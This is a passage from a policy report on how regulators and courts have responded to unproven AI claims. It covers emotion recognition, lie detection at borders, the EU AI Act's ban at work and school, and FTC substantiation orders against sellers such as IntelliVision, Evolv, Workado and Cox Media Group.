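Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the funding, for the project's ethical and legal assessments and its results. The agency released only part of this material, and he sued on 15 March 2019. The General Court ruled on 15 December 2021, more than two years after the project had ended.

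The judges gave Breyer a partial victory. They found that the agency had not fully examined his request and had withheld too much. But according to *iBorderCtrl*, his account of the case, they also allowed the agency to protect the partners' commercial interests by withholding information about the particular technology, including its reliability and the risk of discrimination. He received many documents with large parts blacked out.

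Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023. According to the law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, he no longer disputed that the documents were commercially sensitive, but argued that the public interest outweighed this. The court accepted that the public could have a genuine interest in publicly funded research, but held that such a general interest was not enough. It also held that the lower court had been wrong to treat the partners' duty to respect fundamental rights as a reason to refuse documents that might show whether they had done so, though this did not change the result.

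Breyer presented the judgment as a gain for openness, since officials could no longer treat everything about a project as a trade secret. The gain was limited, because the material most useful for judging the lie detector stayed secret. Some of that material may never have existed. Breyer writes that after two of his parliamentary questions, the Commission had to admit that the project had not evaluated how many people the system classed as liars or how often it was wrong.

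In 2019 the Commission said that independent experts had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions. According to Breyer, the agency later conceded in court that it had never checked whether the project's subject and methods were "scientifically valid". The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the public knows of both through Breyer, who as the plaintiff had every reason to contrast them.

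None of this made anyone retract the claim that the software could detect lies. iBorderCtrl ended in August 2019, when its pilot was originally due to finish. Breyer says that the university's researchers were selling the technology through a company, Silent Talker, and that the EU went on to fund another project, TRESSPASS, which also included a test of travellers' sincerity.

### Microsoft retires emotion labels

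On 21 June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the parts of its Azure Face service that inferred emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and make-up. It closed these attributes to new customers the same day and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

Four years earlier, Microsoft's website had presented these emotions as having universal facial expressions. When it withdrew the feature, the company cited "the lack of consensus on a definition of 'emotions'" and said that the link between expression and feeling did not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. Barrett and colleagues had reached a very similar conclusion in 2019.

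Microsoft also said that emotion labels raised privacy questions, and that customers could use any of the retired attributes to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. The validity argument could not have justified retiring every attribute, because an age estimate can be checked against a birth certificate and a beard is visible in a photograph. For these attributes, Microsoft's case rested on how customers might use them. The service continued to report attributes such as glasses, blur and head angle.

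In the same announcement, Microsoft restricted access to facial recognition but did not withdraw it. The company began requiring customers to apply for permission to use it, and gave existing customers a year to get approval.

In Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, Andrew McStay, who studies the industry, welcomed parts of the decision but warned against reading too much into it. The retirement applied only to Azure Face. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft had promised careful analysis, which McStay called much weaker than a promise to stop. He pointed to a 2020 patent for a system that would score meetings using signals such as body language and facial expressions, and to a tool that picked out expressive audience members for the speaker on a video call.

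Microsoft also kept the retired capabilities for what it called controlled accessibility scenarios, such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people. There is a good case for telling a blind woman that the person opposite her is smiling, since a sighted woman would see the smile. Telling her that he is happy is harder to justify, because it requires inferring a feeling from a face. If that inference is too unreliable for an advertiser in another country, it is too unreliable for her as well, although a mistake in conversation usually does less harm than a lost job.

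Microsoft attributed the change to a revision of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for its products, and said it had consulted researchers inside and outside the company. McStay suspected that the change was "an easy win", because the product did not work and was hurting the company's reputation. He also noted that European legislators were drafting rules on emotion recognition and the FTC had appointed Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology, as an adviser. Microsoft mentioned none of these pressures when it explained the change, so their influence can only be inferred.

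Its main competitors did not follow that year. Amazon's Rekognition still returned labels such as "angry" and "calm", with confidence scores. Amazon cautioned developers in its documentation that the labels described how a face looked and should not be taken as a reading of the person's feelings. The caution is accurate, but a developer who sees "angry" with a score of 95% may easily forget it. In 2020 Google had stopped labelling people in pictures as men or women, but its Cloud Vision service still estimated how likely a face was to show joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

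### Which pressures led to a removal

Of the five cases, only Microsoft's internal review led to the lasting removal of a working feature from general sale. Outside criticism influenced the review, whose reasoning on emotion closely followed published research. Psychologists could show that the emotion labels were unreliable, but switching them off required a decision by Microsoft's managers.

Public ridicule worked much faster. Harrisburg and Lemonade both deleted their announcements within days, before anyone had tested their claims. Ridicule is effective against a published statement because the statement is easy to delete, but for the same reason, outsiders can't tell from the deletion whether any software has changed. Ridicule also depends on the seller making the claim in public. Lemonade could have made the same claim privately to investors or business partners without any public backlash.

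The test of Retorio produced the best evidence about a product on sale, but the company withdrew nothing. Its scores might harm job applicants, but its customers were employers, so the applicants could not take their business elsewhere. Breyer's case over iBorderCtrl took nearly four and a half years and ended with the reliability information still secret. The open letter to Springer may have discouraged other researchers from submitting similar papers, but the decision to reject Harrisburg's paper came before the letter.

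How much a company stood to lose by withdrawing a claim probably mattered as much as the kind of pressure it faced. Emotion labels were a minor part of Microsoft's cloud business, and HireVue had found that analyzing faces added a fraction of a percent to its predictions. Retorio's main product, however, was its personality score. Five cases cannot prove a rule, but a company whose main product is a bad score has a strong reason to defend it until a customer, a court or a regulator makes defending it more damaging than withdrawing it.

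## The European ban on emotion recognition at work and school

In April 2021, two months after Bavarian journalists published their test of Retorio, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* recounts that the draft did not ban emotion recognition at work. Marda and Jakubowska, writing for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, said the draft treated most uses of the technology as "low or minimal" risk. Legislators later added a ban, citing doubts about the science as one reason.

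### How doubt about the science became a legal argument

Within two months of the proposal, two EU bodies asked legislators to ban the use of AI to infer emotions, except for certain health or research purposes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, called this use "highly undesirable" in their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021).

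Elsewhere in the opinion they recommended banning AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven". This request was more radical because it would have made sellers prove their claims, and it would have covered Faception's terrorist classifier and Retorio's personality scores as well as emotion labels. Legislators did not adopt it as a general rule. It would have been hard to apply, since someone would have had to decide whether studies as vaguely described as HireVue's counted as proof.

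The Hungarian data protection authority soon used a similar argument against Budapest Bank, which it fined 250 million forints (about €650,000) on 8 February 2022. Every night, software searched the bank's new recordings of customer-service calls for keywords and guessed how each caller felt. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and employees used the list to decide whom to call back, according to the authority's summary in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) explains that the software also analysed the voices of the bank's staff to measure their performance. The bank had not told callers about any of this because, it said, doing so would have made the introduction to each call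 too long.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, such as keeping its customers. But the company must weigh that interest against the effect on the people concerned. If the software can't tell angry callers from calm ones, it does little to help the bank keep customers, so there is hardly any benefit to justify the intrusion. The authority reasoned similarly and, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022), found that the software predicted emotions poorly and was therefore unsuitable for the bank's purpose.

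Although accuracy was part of the case, most of the violations concerned missing information, customers' inability to object and inadequate safeguards. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* notes that the authority did not declare AI analysis of calls unlawful in general. A bank with equally poor software but much better paperwork might therefore have received a smaller fine. But the authority said that analysing people's emotions was acceptable only in rare situations, such as treating certain patients, and it ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

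In October 2022 the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations against emotion analysis in general. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said in the ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022) that the technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". He said he had yet to see any that satisfied data protection law, and that only systems "backed by science" would last. The ICO promised to investigate organisations that acted irresponsibly, but it named no company and set no standard of evidence for sellers to meet.

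### What Article 5(1)(f) prohibits

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the Act's prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists four conditions, all of which must hold for the ban to apply.

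1. Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it. Both the seller and the employer who buys the system can therefore break the law.
2. The system infers a person's emotions. The Commission interprets this to include identifying an emotion by comparing a face or voice with patterns already programmed into the system. It also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, a term that covers faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats and the way a person types.
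3. The setting is work or education. This includes job interviews, probation and admissions tests, and it protects freelancers and volunteers as well as employees.
4. The system is not intended for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. Therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to look for thieves.

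Legislators explained the ban in Recital 44, part of the Act's non-binding introduction. They wrote of "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology and listed three defects. These match the questions that Barrett and colleagues had asked in 2019: whether angry people usually scowl (limited reliability), whether people who are not angry seldom do (lack of specificity), and whether the answers hold across cultures and situations (limited generalisability). The Commission's guidelines cite the 2019 review.

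The recital's second reason is the imbalance of power at work and in education. A job applicant who refuses to let software analyse her face may lose her chance of the job. This imbalance explains why the ban is limited to those settings, since the scientific defects are just as serious when the software is used on customers in a shop.

### Where the Commission draws the line

The Commission's examples show how similar a lawful system and a prohibited one can be. The examples in the right-hand column all concern workers or students.

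| Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|
| Counting how often a news presenter smiles | Concluding that an employee is happy |
| Tracking anger in customers' voices at a call centre | Tracking anger in the voices of the call centre's staff |
| Inferring emotion from the words of a text | Inferring emotion from a voice or the rhythm of typing |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue to prevent an accident | Monitoring employees' general stress levels |

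The first pair separates detecting a movement from inferring a feeling, as Barrett and colleagues did. The distinction is scientifically sound but hard to enforce. A supermarket could buy a smile counter, rank its cashiers by smiles per hour and treat those at the bottom as unfriendly. The Commission considers a smile covered once somebody uses it to infer an emotion. Here the manager would make that inference, and an inspector looking at the software would find only a count.

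A call centre program that is unlawful to use on employees can still be lawful to use on customers. If Budapest Bank repeated its conduct today, the ban would cover the emotion analysis of its staff, but only the GDPR and the Act's weaker rules would protect its customers. This difference does not depend on the software's accuracy. The Commission does let employees use emotion recognition for their own training, as long as the results do not reach the human resources department or affect their jobs.

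The distinction between text and voice matters for hiring, now that HireVue scores only transcripts. The ban covers inferring an applicant's enthusiasm from her tone of voice, but apparently not from her words alone. Enthusiasm is a construct in both cases, and a claim to measure it from a transcript needs just as much evidence.

Fatigue falls outside the ban because the Act treats it, like pain, as a physical state. Developers can at least check a fatigue detector against hours without sleep or slower reactions, but to check a stress monitor they usually have to rely on what employees report. The Commission nevertheless allows stress monitoring where stress would create a specific danger, for example when someone handles hazardous chemicals. The employer can't use the readings to judge that person's work. Software for detecting burnout or depression in employees remains unlawful, even if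 the employer wants to help them.

### What stays on sale

Outside work and education, companies may still sell emotion recognition to advertisers, shops, police forces and border agencies, unless another law forbids it. The AI Act classifies these systems as high-risk, so sellers will have to manage risks, document the systems and meet requirements on data and accuracy.

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include most emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance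 and to the slow creation of national authorities. The Omnibus left the ban in place.

Even after those dates, systems already on the market will generally be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The EDPB and EDPS objected to a similar exemption in 2021. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

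Article 15 of the Act requires sellers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, which could improve the evidence for these products. Any improvement will depend largely on whether the standards accept labellers' opinions as ground truth.

### Ways around the ban

A seller may try to keep European employers as customers by renaming its product. The Commission warns that calling an emotion an attitude does not avoid the ban, so software that reports an "angry attitude" is still unlawful. The Commission also treats inferring students' interest and attention as emotion recognition, which should stop a school from buying the same software as an "engagement" monitor.

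The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers both emotions and intentions, but the ban itself, in Article 5(1)(f), mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, considers it unclear in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* whether the ban extends to intentions, and gives the example of software that infers from an employee's face that she means to resign. A company selling honesty scores for job interviews could similarly argue that an attempt to deceive is an intention and so falls outside the ban. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both, and the Commission also mentions intentions when it explains the ban's scope, but no court has settled the question.

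Personality may be an even larger gap. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*, which reproduces another of the Act's introductory paragraphs, lists emotions such as shame, contempt and amusement, but no lasting traits. The list is not exhaustive, but conscientiousness is not ordinarily considered an emotion. Retorio could therefore argue that its Big Five scores fall outside the ban, even though the evidence for reading personality from a face is no better than the evidence for reading anger. A system that infers emotions first and uses them to estimate personality would be harder to defend. Software for selecting job applicants is high-risk either way, but its sellers have until December 2027 to prepare.

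It is also unclear whether the ban covers products for which emotion recognition is a side feature, such as a program that transcribes meetings and also reports how the speakers felt. The Future of Privacy Forum points to another problem, the definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, the term covers only data that can uniquely identify a person, and another recital of the AI Act calls for the two laws to be read together. If the Court of Justice applied the GDPR's narrower definition, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban.

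### The case for and against a ban

The ban is strong because a regulator doesn't have to show that a particular product fails. EPIC had no way to test HireVue's scores, and the Hungarian authority had to investigate one bank's use of one program. Under Article 5(1)(f), a regulator has to establish what a system infers, from what data and where it is used, and could learn much of this from the seller's brochure.

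For the same reason, the ban also covers products that work. If a company proved, against a trustworthy record of people's feelings, that its software recognised anger correctly in every country and age group, the company would have answered all three scientific objections in Recital 44. An employer still could not use the software to monitor staff. The imbalance of power would remain, and workers might have even more reason to object, because an accurate system would stop them from keeping their feelings private.

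EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* makes the stronger scientific argument that inferring emotions from outward signs is "likely impossible" because people often show feelings they don't have. The research suggests something close to this for a single face, but "impossible" is too strong for groups, given Cowen and colleagues' results for whole audiences.

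The law does not reflect that difference in the evidence. A school that averaged the expressions of fifty students to learn whether a lesson had bored them would probably break the law, because the software would have to analyse each student's face first. In the Commission's view, a supermarket may use cameras to infer that a customer is about to commit a robbery, provided it has safeguards and does not track its staff. The supermarket's inference has much weaker scientific support, and a mistake could hurt the customer far more than a mistaken average would hurt a student.

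Michel Valstar, who runs the emotion-recognition company BlueSkeye, objected that a broad ban could prevent low-risk uses such as training doctors to be more empathetic, according to Business Reporter's *The ban of the EU's AI Act on emotion AI*. He had a commercial interest, but his example was good. The Commission's later exception for training addresses most of his objection, because it lets doctors practise with the software if the results cannot affect their jobs.

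Roberto Caso argued that the ban was too narrow. In *In the name of security (against science)* (2025), he wrote that legislators had inverted the precautionary principle by admitting serious doubts about the science and then prohibiting the technology only in "very delimited cases". Leaving advertising out is defensible, because a viewer loses little if software wrongly decides that a commercial amused him. But if unreliable science and unequal power justify the ban in an office, they also justify one at passport control, where a traveller has even less power than a job applicant and a false accusation can do her much more harm. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reported in 2024 that an anonymous EU civil servant had made this criticism, citing iBorderCtrl.

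### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2025, authorities have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk at most €350,000, little more than half of what Budapest Bank had to pay under the GDPR.

A year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced a case under any of them, according to the first post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. Sellers may have quietly switched off emotion features for European employers, or regulators may not have started looking, which is plausible given the delays in setting up national authorities. HireVue and Microsoft announced the best-known removals well before the Act became law, so those can't be credited to the ban.

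## United States action against unproven AI claims

No federal law in the United States bans emotion recognition at work. Regulators have relied mainly on the much older duty of substantiation. The FTC (1984), which EPIC later asked to investigate HireVue, explained this duty in a policy statement attached to its decision against the maker of a pain-relief cream.

### How the substantiation rule works

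1. A seller makes an objective claim about a product, such as "our software measures conscientiousness". Implied claims count too, if customers could reasonably take them from the advertisement.
2. By making the claim, the seller also implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests it mentions.
3. The seller must have this evidence before the advertisement appears.
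4. A seller without it has broken the law, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

The FTC can ask a company for its studies and judge whether they are good enough. It does not have to prove that the product is useless.

The FTC says that suing is often inappropriate if a company can prove its claim with evidence gathered after making it. The agency may also consider new studies that clarify the original evidence, but it does not let a company commission a new study to make up for evidence it never had.

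The amount of evidence required depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering the evidence, and the amount of evidence experts consider reasonable. For a company selling interview scores, most of these factors favour requiring strong evidence. Applicants can miss out on jobs if a claim is false, and psychologists who specialise in hiring expect studies of each trait that a test supposedly measures. Following new employees for a year is expensive, which could count in the seller's favour, but a company with many large customers would struggle to argue that it can't afford to do so.

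On 18 May 2023 the FTC unanimously adopted a policy statement on biometric technology, according to the National Law Review's *FTC's New Policy Statement on Biometric Information Provides Clear Warning to Companies* (2023). The statement covers technologies that "use or purport to use biometric information for any purpose", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *FTC Signals Greater Scrutiny of Biometric Information and Technologies*. This wording is broad enough to include software that claims to read personality from a face, whether or not it can. The FTC warned against unsubstantiated claims of validity and reliability as well as accuracy, so a seller could not support a claim that its software "detects anger" merely by showing that the software agreed with labellers.

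Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Articulates Consumer Privacy Concerns* (2023) explains that an accuracy claim is deceptive if it is true only for certain populations and the seller does not clearly say so. A seller of emotion recognition could easily make such a claim, since Cowen and colleagues' model worked on American viewers but failed on Japanese viewers until the researchers rescaled it. The FTC's own example of an unsupported claim was Aura Labs' advertised claim that a phone app measured blood pressure about as accurately as a cuff.

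### IntelliVision and the meaning of "zero bias"

IntelliVision, a California company, sold facial recognition software that let people unlock home security systems with their faces. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company's website claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on "millions of faces". The company also told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

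IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition and publishes the results, so anyone could have checked some of IntelliVision's claims. The results showed that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. In December 2023, the software was not among the 100 best algorithms at matching two pictures of the same person. The FTC also said that IntelliVision had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people and used technology to make extra versions of those pictures. The company also had too little evidence for its promise that no photograph or video could fool the system.

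The final order, issued in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It also requires the company to have competent and reliable testing before making any claim about accuracy, bias or resistance to fakes. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

"Bias" has several meanings, and Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to choose one. He reasoned that IntelliVision had not chosen one either, so it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal rates of false matches and missed matches. This standard could be demanding for sellers of personality scores. Harrisburg University's claim of "no racial bias" would need support in every sense a reader might give it, as would vague terms such as "engagement"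 or "emotional intelligence".

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. When the FTC announced its case against the company, it said Evolv had falsely claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a seven-inch knife reportedly got past a scanner at a school, and someone used it to stab a student. Officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC's complaint also said the scanners detected only metal, as the digital-rights group EFF pointed out.

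A federal judge approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the order, which bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results without "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated this evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate.

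Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The right did not extend to schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or later added more. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, report Evolv's estimate that the eligible customers provided about 4% of its recurring revenue, and found little sign that schools wanted to leave. (An affiliate of their publisher, Hunterbrook, owned Evolv shares.)

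Some schools had sensible reasons to keep Evolv's scanners. One security director in California had police walk through them with a variety of weapons before he relied on them. Many buyers of interview software did less testing. But customer satisfaction is weak evidence for Evolv's claims. In Prince William County, Virginia, the scanners found no guns in their first school year. That would happen if students brought none, if the scanners deterred students from bringing them, or if the scanners missed every gun.

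Cera and Koppelman report that scanners in Dorchester County, Maryland, raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. The scanners raised about one alert for every four scans, and staff found one weapon for every 272 alerts. These scanners did not ignore harmless belongings, though a school may well decide that finding 123 weapons is worth the trouble.

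### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado sold a tool that it claimed could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and released it publicly. Workado nevertheless advertised that the model was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, and said the tool also worked on text from other AI systems.

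The 98.3% accuracy figure came from tests on academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and their model caught only 53.2% of AI-written passages. The students had published these results online, but Workado relied on the academic figure and never tested the tool on the kind of text its customers submitted.

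In April 2025 the FTC announced that the tool's accuracy on general text was "just 53 percent", and an official said it "did no better than a coin toss". This exaggerated the failure, because 53.2% was the share of AI-written text that the model caught. If the students obtained both figures from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the share of human-written texts that the model recognised was

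2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

A coin toss would wrongly flag half of the human-written texts. The tool was far less accurate than Workado claimed. The case was about an accuracy figure quoted without its conditions, but the FTC's announcement also left out an important condition.

The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), it must also post a description of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. Even a description short of a full study might have revealed that the 98.3% figure came from research abstracts. It is less clear what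 evidence will satisfy the FTC. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that standards of evidence for AI performance are still developing.

Workado advertised 98% until about June 2024, nearly a year after OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector because of low accuracy.

### Cox Media Group's "Active Listening"

Starting in 2023, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. They said the service used AI to monitor conversations through phones and other smart devices, and used those conversations to target advertisements at people in a chosen area. They also said those people had consented.

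According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. The companies instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup, and they did not accurately place advertisements in the areas customers had chosen. The supposed consent was people's acceptance of their apps' terms of service. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, it would have broken the law by collecting voice data without adequate consent.

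The companies agreed to pay $930,000 for customer refunds, with $880,000 coming from Cox and $25,000 from each of the others. The FTC issued final orders on 26 August 2026 that prohibit the companies from making false claims about their marketing services, voice data, consent and geographic targeting. The companies must also keep any evidence in their possession that contradicts or casts doubt on a covered claim for five years after they last make that claim, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

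### Why emotion and personality claims were missing

None of these orders concerned software that reads emotion or personality, and the FTC does not appear to have issued one against any seller of such software.

The FTC acted on behalf of schools that bought from Evolv, small businesses that bought from Cox and manufacturers that bought from IntelliVision. The law therefore probably did not prevent it from acting against companies such as HireVue, which made their claims mainly to employers rather than consumers.

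A better explanation is that the FTC chose claims it could easily check. Investigators can look in a bag for a knife, and researchers who build a test for an AI-text detector know who wrote each passage. To challenge claims about detecting anger or conscientiousness, the FTC would need experts to explain why agreement with labellers is not enough. Under the substantiation rule, however, a lack of good ground truth is mainly the seller's problem, because a company that cannot find out whether its software recognises anger has no reasonable basis for saying that it does. HireVue and Microsoft had also dropped their best-known features before the 2023 statement or soon after it, which left the FTC with fewer prominent targets.

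### Cases in Texas and under securities law

State attorneys general can also act against exaggerated claims. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 (a hallucination is a statement the AI has made up). Paxton's office concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

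An error rate that low is very hard to establish. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company that found no errors at all would have to check about

*n* ≈ 3 / *p* = 300,000

summaries, using reviewers who never missed a severe mistake. Even one error would increase the number. The settlement requires Pieces to explain what such figures mean and how it calculated them, or to have an independent auditor support them. The definition matters a great deal here, because a company can lower its rate simply by counting fewer mistakes as severe.

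Securities law applies to AI claims made to investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto, would pay $225,000. Between 2019 and 2023 Delphia had said that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but the SEC found that it did not have this capability. Delphia settled without admitting or denying the findings. As with Active Listening, the company could have checked the claim by asking its own engineers.

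### Slow orders and small payments

The FTC's four cases took a long time and cost the companies little.

| Seller | Disputed claims or contracts date from | Final order | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | Late 2018 | January 2025 | None announced |
| Evolv | April 2022 or earlier | December 2024 | None |
| Workado | November 2022 | August 2025 | None announced |
| Cox and two partners | 2023 | August 2026 | $930,000 |

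Some of the claims had disappeared before the FTC acted publicly. IntelliVision promised zero bias until early 2024, and the companies behind Active Listening had largely wound it down by mid-2024. Private investigations may have prompted these changes. StateScoop reported that Evolv had been under investigation since October 2023. Under a 1984 policy, the FTC requests evidence privately and rarely publicises an inquiry before finishing it. Its silence after EPIC's complaint is therefore weak evidence about whether it questioned HireVue.

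The payments are small partly because the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC could not recover customers' money under section 13(b), the provision it used to take Evolv to court. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argued that the agency could not give schools a right to cancel their contracts either, because this amounted to a refund. Ferguson disagreed, arguing that cancellation stopped Evolv from continuing to profit from contracts it had won with misleading claims. A company that breaks an FTC order risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, but these companies did not face such penalties for their original claims.

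The FTC's other route, its internal hearings, has also become less secure. In March 2026 a federal appeals court overturned an order over Intuit's advertising that the FTC had issued through this process. PPC Land considers settlements such as Cox's less vulnerable, since the companies agreed to the terms. But a company with good lawyers now has more reason to refuse to settle.

The orders also do not require changes to the products. Evolv can keep selling the same scanners if it describes them accurately. None of the four sets of companies admitted the FTC's main allegations. An order can make a company retract a claim, but if a school or employer is happy with the product anyway, only removing the feature would protect its students or job applicants.

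### Rytr and the 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

The FTC's priorities have also changed. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate detailed customer reviews that had little to do with the user's input. The final order barred Rytr from selling a service for writing reviews. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and cancelled the order, after the White House told it to review past decisions that might burden AI innovation. The FTC concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened innovation.

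Ferguson and Holyoak had opposed the Rytr case from the start. It also differed from the other four cases because the FTC had objected to what customers might do with Rytr's tool, not to a false claim about the tool's abilities. Cancelling the order therefore did not weaken the substantiation rule, and the FTC finalised the Workado and Cox orders under Ferguson's chairmanship. But the cancellation showed that an order with a 20-year term may last only a year. *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2023) lists three commissioners as authors, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, all of whom have since left the agency.

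On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal, which deals with the objectives of AI systems, with the agency's earlier work on claims about what AI can do.

The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect truthful and accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards ideological goals may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output, and said that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. President Trump had ordered the agency to address the issue the previous December. According to Reed Smith's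 *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), companies could avoid deception by disclosing, clearly and repeatedly, that their systems put other objectives first.

EFF opposed the FTC's AI policy proposal in the joint *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF* (2026). In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), Noble and Tsukayama urged the agency to withdraw it and said the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, agreed with the FTC that conflicting state laws are a problem. But in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer told the agency to deal with those laws directly, without policing AI outputs.

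The FTC's proposal is also weak on evidence. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) criticizes the agency for offering no evidence for its claims about what consumers expect, although the FTC itself recommended consumer surveys for similar questions in 1984. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical, and the real one is an ordinary case about an exaggerated capability.

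The proposal also fits awkwardly with Ferguson's 2024 opinion on IntelliVision, in which he called the meaning of bias "open to philosophical and political dispute" and declined to settle it. To enforce the new policy, the FTC would have to decide which answers were ideological distortions, often on subjects where people disagree. The disclosure part is more consistent with his earlier view, since a company would be asked to say what it means. But a company could fully disclose its system's aims and still exaggerate what the system can do.

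The FTC stopped taking comments on 31 July 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

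## Capability claims by frontier AI developers and how they were corrected

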